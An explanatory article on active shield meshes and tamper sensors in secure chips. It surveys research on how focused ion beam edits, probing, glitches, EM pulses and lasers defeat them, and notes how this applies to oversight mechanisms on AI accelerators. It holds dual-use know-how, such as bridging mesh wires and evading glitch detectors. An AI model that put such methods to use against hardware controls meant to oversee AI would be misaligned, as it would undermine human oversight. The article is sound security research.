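# Active shield meshes and tamper sensors on chips, and how focused ion beam edits defeat them

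## How attackers reach the wires inside a chip

Bank cards, SIM cards, pay-TV cards and the security chips in phones and laptops hold secrets that their issuers want to keep even from the person carrying the device. An active shield, or shield mesh, helps protect these secrets with a layer of wires over the chip's circuits. The wires carry test signals, and a cut or short circuit raises an alarm. Tamper sensors are small circuits on the same chip that detect signs of an attack, such as light on the silicon, a sudden dip in the supply voltage or an abnormal clock. The main tool for defeating both is the focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that removes material from a chip or adds material to it at a very small scale. The semiconductor industry builds these machines to repair and analyse its own products.

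The same defences have lately come up in discussions of AI accelerators, the high-performance chips that train and run AI models. Some researchers want these chips to report or limit what their owners do with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user of the chip then becomes a possible attacker. A bank-card chip and an AI accelerator differ enormously in size and price, but the physical problem is much the same. In both cases, the attacker has the chip on a laboratory bench, with nobody watching, and wants to reach particular wires inside it.

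### The die and its package

The working part of a chip is the die, a thin rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. The transistors lie in one face of the die. Above them are layers of metal wiring, separated by insulator and joined by short vertical connections called vias. The lowest layers have the finest and densest wires, and the top layers have wider wires that are further apart. A thin coat of silicon oxide or nitride, called the passivation, covers the top metal and protects the chip from its environment. The face with the wiring is the front side, and the opposite face, which is bare silicon, is the back side. An attacker coming from the front has to get through every metal layer above the target wire, which is why designers put shield meshes in the top metal.

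The number of metal layers in smartcard chips has grown considerably. The processors that Kömmerling and Kuhn worked on in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) mostly had two metal layers and features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre. By 2007, card makers were typically using seven layers and features of 0.13 to 0.18 micrometres, according to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020).

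The packaging determines which side of the chip an attacker reaches first. In a wire-bonded package, the usual form in a bank card, the manufacturer glues the die down by its back, runs thin gold or aluminium wires from the front side to the outer contacts, and covers everything with epoxy resin. Removing the resin exposes the front side, including the shield. In a flip-chip package, the die is upside down, with solder bumps connecting its front side directly to the package below, so a mesh in the top metal layer faces away from the person opening the chip. Worth, Herschbein and colleagues (2013) observed in *Silicon and Package Preparation Options for Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Circuit Editing* that the industry's switch to flip-chip for high-value products had made the bare back side easy to reach, which greatly helped ion beam editing.

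### What attackers want, and how far in they go

Cryptographic keys are the classic target. *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) also lists firmware, the configuration data of programmable chips, personal data stored on the device, the random numbers that cryptographic protocols depend on, and the settings that control permissions. An attacker who targets those settings wants to change the chip's behaviour and may not care about learning a secret. For example, the attack could make a phone stop counting wrong PIN guesses, or make an accelerator stop checking whether it has a licence to run.

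The gain from breaking one chip varies just as much. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key across all subscribers, so one broken card let a pirate make any number of copies. Anderson notes that breaking a bank card lets the attacker loot one account.

Attacks differ in how much of the chip they disturb. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed. The attacker manipulates the supply voltage or the clock so that the processor makes a mistake (a glitch attack), or infers secrets from its power consumption. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that once an attacker has worked out such an attack for a given processor and software version, they can usually repeat it on another card within seconds, and the card shows no damage. An invasive attack opens the package and makes contact with the circuits. It takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroys the packaging. Skorobogatov introduced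 an intermediate class, semi-invasive attacks, in *Semi-Invasive Attacks* (2001). The attacker opens the package but leaves the passivation layer intact, and works through it with lasers, ultraviolet light, X-rays or electromagnetic fields. These attacks need much cheaper equipment than invasive ones.

An invasive attack on one chip can help attackers compromise others. Non-invasive attacks require detailed knowledge of the processor and its software, whereas invasive attacks require very little initial knowledge and use similar techniques across many products. Attackers therefore often open a few chips first and use what they learn to design a cheap, repeatable non-invasive attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this happen many times in pay-TV piracy. A shield that stops the initial invasive attack may also prevent the non-invasive one that would have followed.

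### The focused ion beam

Microprobing means reading or forcing a signal inside a working chip through an electrical contact with one of its wires. In the 1990s, attackers opened a small hole in the passivation, often with a laser, and lowered a fine metal needle onto the wire under a microscope. An individual could afford the equipment. A complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars new, and Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble one from second-hand test equipment for under ten thousand.

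Needles and laser cutters became much less useful as wires shrank and chips gained more metal layers. *Tamper resistance and hardware security*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides (Skorobogatov, 2014), reports that needles were of limited use on chips with features of 0.35 micrometres or less, and that laser cutters could get no deeper than the second metal layer. Attackers turned to focused ion beams for the work these tools could no longer do.

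A FIB workstation resembles a scanning electron microscope, but it directs a beam of ions, usually gallium, at the sample. At low intensity the beam forms an image. At higher intensity it mills material away, and with suitable gases the operator can also deposit new metal or insulator. Anderson gives the useful resolution as under 10 nanometres. In 1999 the machines could already make holes up to 12 times deeper than they were wide, which matters a great deal for getting between the wires of a mesh. Attackers still use probe needles alongside the FIB. They mill a narrow hole down to a buried wire, fill it with metal, and deposit a pad a few micrometres across on the surface, large enough for an ordinary probe to land on. They can also use the machine to make a circuit edit, a change to a finished chip's wiring made by cutting connections and adding new ones.

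Chipmakers need these abilities because wiring mistakes and logic errors still get through design checks, as the conference tutorial *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam) as a Microchip Circuit Edit Tool* (2025) explains. For many simple corrections, an edited sample behaves essentially as the revised product will, and it is ready weeks or months before the factory can deliver that product. Electronic Design's *FIB Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable in Advanced Node Design* contrasts the small cost of an edit with the $5 million to $10 million typical of a new lot of wafers. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, adds that edited prototypes let software teams and customers start work early. Each new generation of chips therefore creates commercial demand for machines that can edit it, and attackers can use those machines too. They also face the same limits as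 chipmakers. Akerson warns newcomers that even expert operators do not succeed every time.

Few attackers need to own a focused ion beam workstation. In 1996 the machines cost several million dollars, and pirates with small budgets rented time on them from semiconductor companies. Three years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a modern workstation at less than half a million dollars and the rent at a few hundred dollars an hour. They counted more than a hundred organisations that had one. Wang and colleagues reported a rent of a couple of hundred dollars an hour in 2017, and Anderson about a hundred in 2020, since physics and materials laboratories now commonly have the machines too. These figures cover only machine time, and most of the effort in an invasive attack goes into working out where to point the beam.

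### From package to wire

An invasive attack begins with opening the package without destroying the chip. This has never been very difficult with smartcards. In the 1990s, undergraduates did it with materials from a pharmacy or a school chemistry laboratory.

The attacker next learns the layout by taking sample chips apart one layer at a time, which destroys them, photographing each layer, and using software to turn the images into a circuit diagram. According to *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), a Cambridge team did this to Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such work usually took about six specimens of a chip. Commercial laboratories now sell the service. Anderson quotes a Chinese price of 30 cents per gate (the basic unit of digital logic), or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates. The attacker may need only enough of the circuit to identify the wires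 that carry the secret and anything that guards them. Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker must then find the same spot on an intact chip, where upper layers hide it, by measuring from visible reference points.

Then the attacker reaches the wire, usually with the ion beam, and reads or changes it. In a smartcard, attackers prefer to target the bus, the bundle of lines that carries all data between memory and processor. A bus usually had more than 20 lines, too many to probe at once, but an attacker could repeat the same transaction with two to four probes in different places and combine the recordings. Editing the chip was more powerful. In the typical attack that Anderson and Kuhn describe, the ion beam disconnected almost the entire processor from the bus, leaving little more than the memory and a counter that stepped through its addresses. A single probe was then enough to read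 the whole memory, and the card's software could not control what was read.

Whether the wires are getting easier to reach depends on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues observe that smaller features and more metal layers make a target harder to find, while ion beams and electron microscopes keep getting cheaper. In older chips the memory, processor and bus were visible as separate blocks, but later designs scatter the logic so thoroughly that Anderson compares one of them to a random sea of gates. Anderson also noted that security chips had mostly stopped shrinking at around 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were aiming for 9, so attackers were catching up with smartcards. Features on leading-edge accelerators keep shrinking, so the smartcard trend may not hold for them.

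### The first defences on the chip

An attack on a tamper-evident device leaves visible traces, which by O'Gara and colleagues' definition an inspector can notice quickly and cheaply. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not for all relevant ones. A tamper-responsive device reacts to the attack, for example by erasing its keys.

Whether a system needs tamper evidence or tamper resistance depends on who holds the device. If thieves take a bank card to a laboratory, its owner will probably notice it is missing and the bank can cancel the key, so Kömmerling and Kuhn regarded tamper evidence as the main concern for banking. A pay-TV pirate has bought the card legitimately and will report nothing, so the system depends on tamper resistance. An AI chip meant to constrain its owner is closer to the pay-TV card, unless somebody inspects the chip.

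For a long time smartcards had very little protection. Industry executives later told Anderson that no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995, and that manufacturers had relied on small size, obscure designs and the scarcity of test equipment. Satellite television changed this because broadcasters held film rights for one or two countries but transmitted across Europe, which created a market for forged cards and left many students keen to make them.

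When Anderson and Kuhn surveyed smartcard defenses in 1996, the most they found against physical access was a sensor that checked whether the passivation was still there, or a light sensor under an opaque coating. Card makers often left these unused, and an attacker could fairly easily detect and avoid them. One family of cards had an alarm for slow clocks, but ordinary card readers set it off so often that the cards' operating system no longer used it.

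The most heavily protected device in the paper was the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor microcontroller for payment terminals and pay-TV systems. It encrypted everything it stored in external memory and could erase its key on an alarm. A variant, the DS5002FPM, had an extra metal layer over the die, and according to the manual, any attempt to remove or probe through this layer would destroy the security lock or key bits. Kuhn broke the DS5002FP without opening it, so a metal layer over the die could not have helped. Kuhn fed guessed instructions into the external memory connection, watched how the chip reacted, and worked out enough of the encryption to make the processor output its own memory. The attack used an ordinary computer and about $300 of extra equipment.

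The paper also argued more broadly that the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. A senior official at a military agency told the two authors that, with such access, a capable and motivated opponent can't be kept from a chip's contents, and a defender can at most impose cost and delay.

Shield meshes were new at the time. Anderson credits the chipmaker STM with the first, in 1995. Kömmerling and Kuhn examined the mesh on STM's ST16SF48A smartcard processor and named two Dallas chips that also had meshes, the DS5002FPM and the DS1954. They considered meshes one of the more effective ways to hinder probing with needles, but were surprised at how badly manufacturers had implemented them. On the ST16SF48A, some bus lines extended several micrometres beyond the edge of the mesh, where attackers could probe them. Some mesh wires were power lines that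 an attacker could cut without consequence. The worst flaw was that a breach only set a flag and relied on the card's software to erase the memory, even though attackers routinely began by disabling the part of the processor that executes software.

Their own proposals mostly tried to make a defence inseparable from the chip's normal operation. They designed a clock sensor that the processor must trigger at every start-up, so a chip with a dead sensor never runs. They wanted factory test circuits placed on the strips of silicon that the saw destroys when it cuts up the wafer. Manufacturers were only blowing a fuse to disconnect these circuits (the paper shows such a fuse on a Motorola MC68HC05SC2x), and attackers were reconnecting them. They also proposed an address counter that physically cannot step through the whole memory.

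Kömmerling and Kuhn judged that none of these defences would stop a carefully planned attack with an ion beam. A smartcard has no battery, so an attacker can disable the erasing mechanism before powering up the chip. Only larger modules that stored their secrets in battery-backed memory, such as the DS1954 or IBM's 4758 cryptographic processor, could respond to tampering at any time, and they still rated erasure as highly effective for those modules.

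## How an active shield mesh detects a cut

The meshes that Kömmerling and Kuhn criticised in 1999 had gaps at the edges and wires that an attacker could cut without consequence. Later meshes work on the same principle, but designers have varied the routes of the wires and the signals sent through them.

### One check from start to finish

An active shield repeatedly tests its mesh wires while the chip is running. A pattern generator produces a string of bits, and driver circuits put each bit on one end of a mesh wire as a high or low voltage. The signals cross the chip in the top metal layer to a comparator, which checks them against a reference copy of the same bits. In the usual arrangement, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions*, the reference copy travels through a lower metal layer. If the two versions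 agree, the test repeats with new bits. If they differ, the comparator raises an alarm, and the chip can then erase its secrets or stop generating them.

When an attacker mills through a wire that should carry a 1, the far end loses its driver and its voltage settles at some other level. If the comparator reads that level as a 0, the alarm goes off at once. If it reads a 1, it misses the cut until the wire should carry a 0, so the bits have to keep changing. Neighbouring wires also need different bits, because two wires that touch take on the same voltage, and the comparator can detect the short circuit only when their bits should differ.

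A bank card has no battery, so nothing monitors the mesh while the card is in an ion beam machine. Detecting a cut depends on whether every wire delivers the right bits when the card next starts up. Briais, Cioranesco and colleagues (2012) point out in *Random Active Shield* that a mesh also doesn't stop anyone from learning the layout from sample chips.

### Winding, parallel and crossed wires

The simplest layout is a single wire that winds back and forth over the protected area. It needs very few drivers, and a cut anywhere along it breaks the circuit. But every part of the wire carries the same signal, so an attacker can join two neighbouring bends with a short bridge of deposited metal. The signal then flows through the bridge, and the attacker can remove the wire between the two points to reach the circuits below. Of the layouts that Wang and colleagues compared, this was the easiest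 to reroute.

Many parallel wires with separate signals make rerouting harder. A bridge between neighbouring wires joins two different signals and sets off the alarm, so the attacker has to build a separate detour for every wire in the way. This design needs a driver and a receiver for each wire. It also leaves straight gaps between the wires across the whole mesh, and a hole narrow enough to fit in a gap can reach the circuits below without touching the mesh.

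A second layer of wires at right angles to the first divides the long gaps between wires into a grid of small openings. A wire carrying secret data that runs along a gap in one layer has to pass under the wires of the other. Rerouting is also harder, because the attacker must clear a larger window in the upper layer to work on the lower one.

The two layers can also run in the same direction, with the lower one shifted by half the spacing so that its wires lie beneath the gaps in the upper one. Seen from above, this covers more of the chip than a single layer does. But it only works if both layers have the same spacing. Upper metal layers have larger minimum dimensions than lower ones, so the lower layer has to use the upper layer's wider spacing.

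Wang and colleagues studied the effect of these choices on the layout of a system-on-chip, a complete computer on one die, in a 32-nanometre design library. They calculated how much of the area of the wires carrying an encryption key could be reached by a hole milled straight down without damaging the mesh. They did not run experiments with an ion beam. Two crossed layers left the least area exposed, while two offset layers did little better than one because of the lost spacing. Considerable area remained exposed even under the crossed layers, and the researchers judged active shields not very efficient against this kind of attack. They also warn that manufacturing processes with similar feature sizes can differ a lot in vulnerability, depending on the thickness of the insulation between layers.

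### The random active shield

The repeating pattern of a regular mesh makes it easy to see under a microscope which segments belong to the same wire, and an attacker needs to know this before rerouting any of them. Briais and colleagues proposed hiding these connections with "spaghetti routing", in which the wires turn at random through the top two metal layers.

The method treats the two layers as a grid of sites. Software looks for a closed path that passes through every site exactly once (a Hamiltonian circuit). Such a path leaves no holes in the mesh because it covers every site, and it has no short circuits because it never returns to a site it has already used. The software then cuts the path into several pieces, and each piece becomes a separate wire with its own random bits. It has to find the whole path first because laying the wires one at a time could cut some of the remaining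 sites off from the rest.

Such a path does not exist on every grid. If the sites are coloured alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, each step changes colour. A path that returns to its start must therefore have an even number of steps, so a grid with an odd number of sites has no Hamiltonian circuit. Two stacked layers together always have an even number of sites, and Briais and colleagues give a construction that works for any two-layer rectangular grid, so a designer can be sure the software will find a mesh.

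The constructed path is an orderly zigzag. To scramble it, the authors used a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes and keeps the ones that improve a score. Here the score is the entropy of the path's directions:

H = −Σ P(d) log₂ P(d)

P(d) is the share of steps that run in direction d. In a two-layer mesh, steps can run lengthwise, crosswise or between the layers. The score is highest, at log₂ 3 (about 1.585 bits), when all three are equally common. A mesh over a register holding a 128-bit key reached 1.574 bits after 1 hour and 45 minutes of computing. One over a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, reached 1.554 bits after 3 hours and 54 minutes. Computing time is no obstacle, because the program was an unoptimised prototype and a designer only needs to run it once per chip design.

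A high score means the wires turn evenly in all directions, though it is less clear that this makes them hard to trace. Briais and colleagues expect a mesh with ten or more signals to be very difficult to unravel. But an attacker who has reconstructed a smartcard's circuits from photographs has already used software to trace far more wires than that. Chips made from the same masks also share the same mesh layout, so the attacker only has to trace it once.

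The paper concedes much of this. It acknowledges that its mesh deters no better than a regular one once the attacker knows the layout, and it accepts the label of security by obscurity. It defends the design on the grounds that security certification gives credit for making this stage of an attack harder. It also suggests that a future mesh could change, during operation, where it divides the long path into separate wires.

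### Why the bits must be unpredictable

A mesh fails if the attacker can supply the bits the comparator expects. If the pattern never changes, the attacker can record it once, feed a copy into the far ends of the wires, and then cut them anywhere before that point. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) add in *Defense-in-Depth* that the attacker must not be able to control the generator either, since a pattern the attacker has chosen is as easy to imitate as one that never changes.

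A shield patented by the French company Tiempo Secure uses a chain of small cells that work without a clock, and it has no pattern. A request signal passes from cell to cell, and when it reaches the end, an acknowledgment travels back. A cut anywhere in the chain stops the acknowledgment, and its absence reveals the attack. Mateescu, Serwe and colleagues (2020) analysed this design in *Modeling an Asynchronous Circuit Dedicated to the Protection Against Physical Attacks*, using software that explores every possible state of a model. They showed that two correctly connected cells behave exactly like one. A chain of any length therefore does too, so they only had to examine attacks on two or three cells.

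In the model, the shield detected every wire stuck at a fixed voltage and every realistic cut. It detected four of the six possible short circuits around a cell. The other two join a request wire to the acknowledgment wire next to it. The signal then turns back early, so the cells before that point behave like a shorter, intact shield, while the cells beyond it no longer protect anything. Mateescu and colleagues consider this attack impossible in practice because the two wires lie in different metal layers and joining them would damage the entire chip. That may be too optimistic, since ion beam operators routinely connect wires in different layers.

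A mesh that uses a pattern needs bits an attacker can't predict, and bits that look random can still be predictable. They are often generated by a linear-feedback shift register, a small circuit that computes each new bit as a fixed sum of earlier ones. An attacker who records a short stretch of its output can work out the rule by solving a set of linear equations, and can then predict every later bit.

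Cioranesco, Danger and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptographically secure shields*, based their shield on a block cipher instead. A block cipher scrambles data using a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly predict its output, even after seeing a great deal of it. They chose SIMON, a cipher designed to need little circuitry, and used independent mesh lines. They say theirs was the first chip with a digital shield to appear in the open literature. In a 2017 version, Ngo and colleagues sent different data down each line and ran the cipher in a chained mode, where each block of output depends on the one before.

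If an attacker cuts k lines and feeds guessed bits into their far ends, each guess is right with probability 1/2. The attacker therefore passes one check with probability 2⁻ᵏ and m independent checks with probability 2⁻ᵏᵐ. With four cut lines, the chance of passing one check is 1 in 16, and the chance of passing ten is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With one cut line, the chance of passing 20 checks is about one in a million.

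The k in the exponent is correct only if the lines carry independent bits. If they all carried the same bit, one correct guess would work for every line, and the probability would be 2⁻ᵐ however many lines the attacker cut.

Signals cross a tangled mesh rather slowly because each of its many vias adds about one ohm of resistance, but Briais and colleagues consider slow checks sufficient. At a thousand checks a second, the 20 checks in the example take 20 milliseconds.

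Unpredictable bits do not expose a cut if the attacker joins the two ends of a removed section of wire with a metal bridge, because the correct bits still reach the comparator. Cioranesco and colleagues write that their structure can be proven secure against state-of-the-art invasive attacks. Weiner, Manich and colleagues, in *The Low Area Probing Detector as a Countermeasure Against Invasive Attacks*, think an attacker could probably get around it by depositing bypass lines on top of the passivation. Weiner and colleagues seem to be right, because a cipher makes the bits hard to guess, but an attacker who builds a bridge does not need to guess them. Independent lines still add to the attacker's work, because each one needs its own bridge.

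### Analog shields and probe detectors

An analog shield measures an electrical property of the mesh wires instead of checking the bits they carry. Every wire has some capacitance, so it stores a small amount of charge. Capacitance and resistance together determine how quickly the wire's voltage can change, and cutting or thinning the wire alters them. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker can make room for a hole by shaving off part of a mesh wire, leaving enough metal to carry the signal. A digital shield still receives the right bits, but an analog shield may detect the longer delay. Analog shields also need no test patterns and take up less area than digital ones.

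Their weakness is that the normal value is uncertain, because no two wires are made exactly alike and their electrical behaviour shifts with temperature and supply voltage. The alarm threshold has to allow for this variation, so an attacker whose changes stay within the allowance goes undetected. Briais and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer digital shields. Wang and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as features shrink.

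*Detection of probing attempts in secure ICs* (Manich, Wamser and Sigl, 2012) applies the same kind of measurement to the wires that carry the secrets, without any mesh. A probe that touches a bus line adds capacitance, which slows the line's signals slightly. The paper's probe attempt detector checks for this delay by comparing similar lines. According to Weiner and colleagues, the circuit sends the same periodic signal down all the lines at once. Logic gates at the far end produce a pulse whenever one line lags behind another, and a longer lag makes a longer pulse. Each pulse drains some charge from a capacitor. If the capacitor's voltage falls below a threshold earlier than normal, the detector raises an alarm.

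A change in temperature or supply voltage affects all the lines in much the same way, so comparing them with each other helps separate tampering from these changes. In simulations, the detector remained stable over a range of temperatures and supply voltages. It also responds to a probe's electrical load from either side of the chip.

It has to detect a tiny effect. Weiner and colleagues put the capacitance of good commercial probes at tens of femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads) and assumed 100 femtofarads for a bus line about 1.3 millimetres long. The extra delay is approximately proportional to the capacitance the probe adds.

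Their own low area probing detector uses no capacitor and instead races pairs of lines against each other. It delays one line by a small fixed amount, then the other. Normally the undelayed line wins, so the two lines take turns winning. If a probe slows one line by more than the fixed delay, that line loses both races. An attacker could escape detection by loading every line equally, but this would require a probe on each line, and there is little room around a chip for so many.

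The team simulated 2,000 copies of the detector in a 65-nanometre process, with random manufacturing differences. With the shorter of two fixed delays, some copies raised an alarm when no probe was attached. The longer delay prevented these false alarms but left a range of probe capacitances, about 25 femtofarads wide, in which a probe would set off the alarm on some chips and not on others. In the worst combination of temperature, voltage and manufacturing conditions, the first design could not reliably detect a probe of 40 femtofarads. After the team resized the transistors in one stage, the detector could just barely do so.

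A missed probe exposes the secrets, and a false alarm may erase the keys on an honest customer's card. People in the industry told Weiner and colleagues that reliability was one of their most important design goals. One way to reduce errors is to take a majority vote over repeated measurements. If each of five measurements is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Voting does much less to remove errors caused by temperature or supply voltage, because those errors are not independent.

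Another remedy is to calibrate each chip. Weiner, Wieser and colleagues (2019), in *A calibratable detector for invasive attacks*, could detect loads of 23 femtofarads or less this way. Moghadas Tabatabaei Zavareh (2024), in the dissertation *Sensors for Data Bus Protection*, which the chipmaker Infineon supported, objects to the effort this takes at the factory. The manufacturer has to determine a value for each pair of lines on each chip and store it where an attacker cannot change it.

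The dissertation proposes turning each bus line into a ring oscillator during the test, which is a loop of circuits that switches back and forth by itself at a frequency that depends on the line's capacitance. A probe lowers the frequency. The design aims to detect probes with a capacitance of 20 femtofarads in a process below 40 nanometres, with little or no calibration. The evidence for it comes from simulations. *ROPAD+* (Moghadas, Pehl and Sigl, 2022) reintroduces some calibration for bus lines of unequal length, which are harder to compare. Transistors also slow down over the years, and a detector has to distinguish this from the effect of a probe.

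Detectors of this type test the bus before a sensitive operation and cannot test it while it carries data. A probe that makes contact just after the test would go undetected until the next one.

### What a mesh costs

A mesh takes up at least one whole metal layer, and the crossed, offset and random layouts take up two. The chip's other wires have to fit into the remaining layers, which makes those more congested. Wang and colleagues consider a mesh poorly suited to chips with few metal layers or tight cost margins.

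Secure-IC, where several of the random active shield's inventors worked, advertises a way around this in its commercial mesh, *Active Shield*. According to the product sheet, the mesh can share the topmost layers with the power grid, so the customer does not have to give up a layer. Power lines take up room that monitored wires could have used, and the sheet gives no figures for how densely such a mesh covers the chip.

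The factory's design rules also restrict the mesh. Briais and colleagues describe several for a 130-nanometre process. Wires that run side by side for too long can merge during manufacture, so designers have to limit the length of parallel stretches. Large wires also collect electric charge during processing, which can destroy the transistors connected to them. Frequent changes between layers help prevent this damage, which suits a randomly routed mesh better than a straight one.

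The generator, the drivers and the comparator need silicon area and power. Rahman and colleagues warn that a cipher-based generator is a large addition when the circuit under the mesh is small, such as a single encryption core. Briais and colleagues find that shielding uses few resources compared with a smartcard's memory. These views are compatible, since a generator much larger than one small block may still be a small addition when it serves the whole chip.

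Weiner and colleagues compared the cryptographically secure shield with the two probe detectors, using versions designed for the same STMicroelectronics 65-nanometre process. The shield needed more than a hundred times the area of the low area detector, and the probe attempt detector needed about ten times. The comparison favours the low area detector because its figure counts only the transistors, while the other two figures come from finished layouts, but this can't explain most of such a large difference. The shield also runs continuously, and in one second it uses several orders of magnitude more energy than one run of the low area detector.

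A mesh takes more resources than a probe detector, but it covers everything beneath it. A probe detector does not respond when an attacker uses an ion beam to cut an alarm wire or reconnect a blown fuse, because these edits add no load to the bus. If a mesh covers that spot, the attacker has to deal with its wires before making the edit.

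## Light, voltage, clock and temperature sensors, and what an alarm triggers

A mesh detects damage only to its own wires. An attacker can fire a laser at a transistor, or disturb the supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second, without damaging the mesh, so secure chips also carry tamper sensors. NXP, which makes smartcard chips, lists sensors for voltage, clock, temperature and light among its hardware defences. The idea goes back at least to 1994, when the patent *Method for increasing the security of an integrated circuit* (1997) was filed. It describes a chip with sensors for low temperature, a slow clock and excess supply voltage.

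### Light

Light that enters silicon frees electrons, which produce a small current in a photodiode. In the dark of a sealed package, only a tiny leakage current flows. A light detector compares the photodiode's current with a threshold somewhat above this leakage. A current above the threshold suggests that someone has opened the package or is shining a laser at the die. The patent *Circuit for a focused ion beam (FIB) sensor* mentions an earlier design that used a photodiode in this way to stop people from analysing a circuit.

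A laser attack depends on the same effect. The freed electrons can briefly switch a transistor and change a bit or an instruction. But a laser spot can be very small, so a photodiode elsewhere on the die may receive too little light to react. The CCDB (2012), which develops the Common Criteria standard for security certification, cites light sensors as a defence whose effectiveness depends on the chip's physical layout. An attacker can also avoid triggering light sensors by working in the dark, and the vacuum chamber of an ion beam machine is already dark.

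### Voltage and clock

A processor works in steps set by its clock. Between ticks, signals pass through chains of logic gates to storage cells called flip-flops, which record the value present at the next tick. The slowest chain limits the clock's speed. Kömmerling and Kuhn used this timing to explain glitch attacks. If a tick comes too early, some flip-flops record an old value, and the processor may carry out the wrong instruction. A disturbance in the supply voltage can have the same effect, because the voltage affects how transistors switch.

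The simplest voltage sensor compares the supply with a fixed reference. Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector* describes one, for a family of wireless chips, that resets the chip when the external supply or the internal voltage falls below a safe threshold. *Voltage glitch detectors* (Rueger, Seward and Yuan, 2025), a patent owned by the chipmaker Silicon Labs, describes a sensor that compares the supply with a filtered copy of it. The copy follows slow changes, such as a draining battery, but lags behind sudden ones, so a large gap between the two indicates a glitch.

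Other detectors measure what a glitch does to the timing of the logic. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, has four. The datasheet, quoted in *RP2350 as a controlled glitching platform*, states that they detect a loss of timing margin, which can result from interference with the clock or the supply voltage. *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), by IOActive, a security company that tested the chip, describes the circuit. Each detector contains two storage cells that should always hold the same value, and a gate that raises an alarm when they differ. A glitch that changes only one cell sets off the alarm immediately. One cell receives its next value through a delay, so a glitch that changes both cells makes them disagree one clock tick later.

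A detector of this kind has to trigger slightly before the logic it protects fails. Nordic Semiconductor tunes the detectors in a newer chip family to do this, so that the chip can react before an error spreads.

Clock monitors measure frequency and need a lower limit as well as an upper one. A slow clock causes no errors, but it makes the chip easier to observe. Kömmerling and Kuhn noted that an electron microscope can show the voltages on a chip's wires without touching them, but can follow a non-repeating signal only up to a few megahertz. An attacker who slows the clock enough can therefore record the bus in a single run.

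A low-frequency sensor can charge a capacitor between clock ticks and discharge it at each tick. If the next tick comes too late, the capacitor's voltage crosses the threshold. The clock monitor in Agile Analog's *Tamper detection IP*, a set of ready-made circuits for chip designers, uses a ring oscillator to detect both glitches and changes in frequency. The oscillator provides a time reference that does not depend on the clock under test.

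A chip can also avoid relying on an outside clock. NXP lists an internal clock, independent of the card reader's, among its defences. Kömmerling and Kuhn suggested making the internal clock irregular, so that 1,000 external ticks would produce between 200 and 300 internal ones. This makes it harder for an attacker to predict when a particular instruction will run.

### Temperature

The voltage across a silicon diode falls by about 2 millivolts for each degree of warming, so a temperature sensor can compare a diode's voltage with a reference that hardly changes with temperature. Designers set one threshold just below the chip's permitted range and another just above it. Heat can cause logic errors, and cold makes static memory keep its contents longer after the power goes off, which gives an attacker time to read keys that should have disappeared. Temperature also shifts the readings of other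 sensors, so keeping it within limits makes their thresholds more reliable.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Sensor readings vary even when nobody is attacking the chip, and the designer has to decide how large a deviation should count as an attack. Suppose a sensor checks the supply voltage a thousand times a second. In normal use, its readings scatter around the correct value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millivolts. An attack lowers the voltage by 80 millivolts for one reading, with the same scatter. With these invented figures, the choice of threshold has the following effect:

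| Alarm when the voltage drops by | Average time between false alarms | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 millivolts | under 1 second | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 60 millivolts | 12 days | 1 in 44 |
| 70 millivolts | 25 years | 1 in 6 |

A chip with the first setting would be unusable, and the last setting lets an attacker through after a few tries. The attacker will also look for the smallest dip that still causes a useful error. If a dip of 60 millivolts is enough, the last setting misses five attacks in six. A good threshold exists only if the smallest harmful disturbance is clearly larger than those in normal use.

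In *Reliability analysis of digital sensors against perturbations of FPGAs*, Guilley, Newell and Porteboeuf evaluate a sensor like a medical test. They estimate its rates of true and false alarms and plot one against the other, so a designer can compare sensors across all thresholds.

IOActive tested how well the RP2350's detectors catch voltage faults at each of their four sensitivity settings. The team ran a simple counting loop on the chip, disturbed the supply voltage, and recorded how often the count went wrong without an alarm. At the lowest setting, where the detectors are effectively off, this happened almost 14% of the time in the most successful series of attempts. The next setting made no noticeable difference. The rate fell to nearly 7% at the third setting and to about one in 625,000 at the highest.

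Even at that rate, the team achieved an undetected success in under six hours on average, because its equipment could make about 30 attempts a second. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and the team knew exactly when it ran. IOActive estimates that a real attack by this method could take several months if the software also had its own protections. The published results don't cover false alarms, so they don't show the drawbacks of the highest setting for a customer.

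### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory, which permanently stores keys and security settings. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company extended the deadline and doubled the prize. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winning attacks and described a fifth by Hextree, a security team the company had hired to evaluate the chip.

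Hextree found that the detectors caught many voltage glitches at the highest sensitivity, but missed enough for an attack to be feasible with some effort. The team therefore did most of its work with electromagnetic pulses from a small coil above the chip. These pulses disturb only a small area and did not set off the detectors. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), written by the winners and Hextree's Thomas Roth, points out that the detectors measure at fixed spots on the die. Kévin Courdesses avoided the detectors with a laser aimed at the back of the chip, using home-built equipment on a limited budget.

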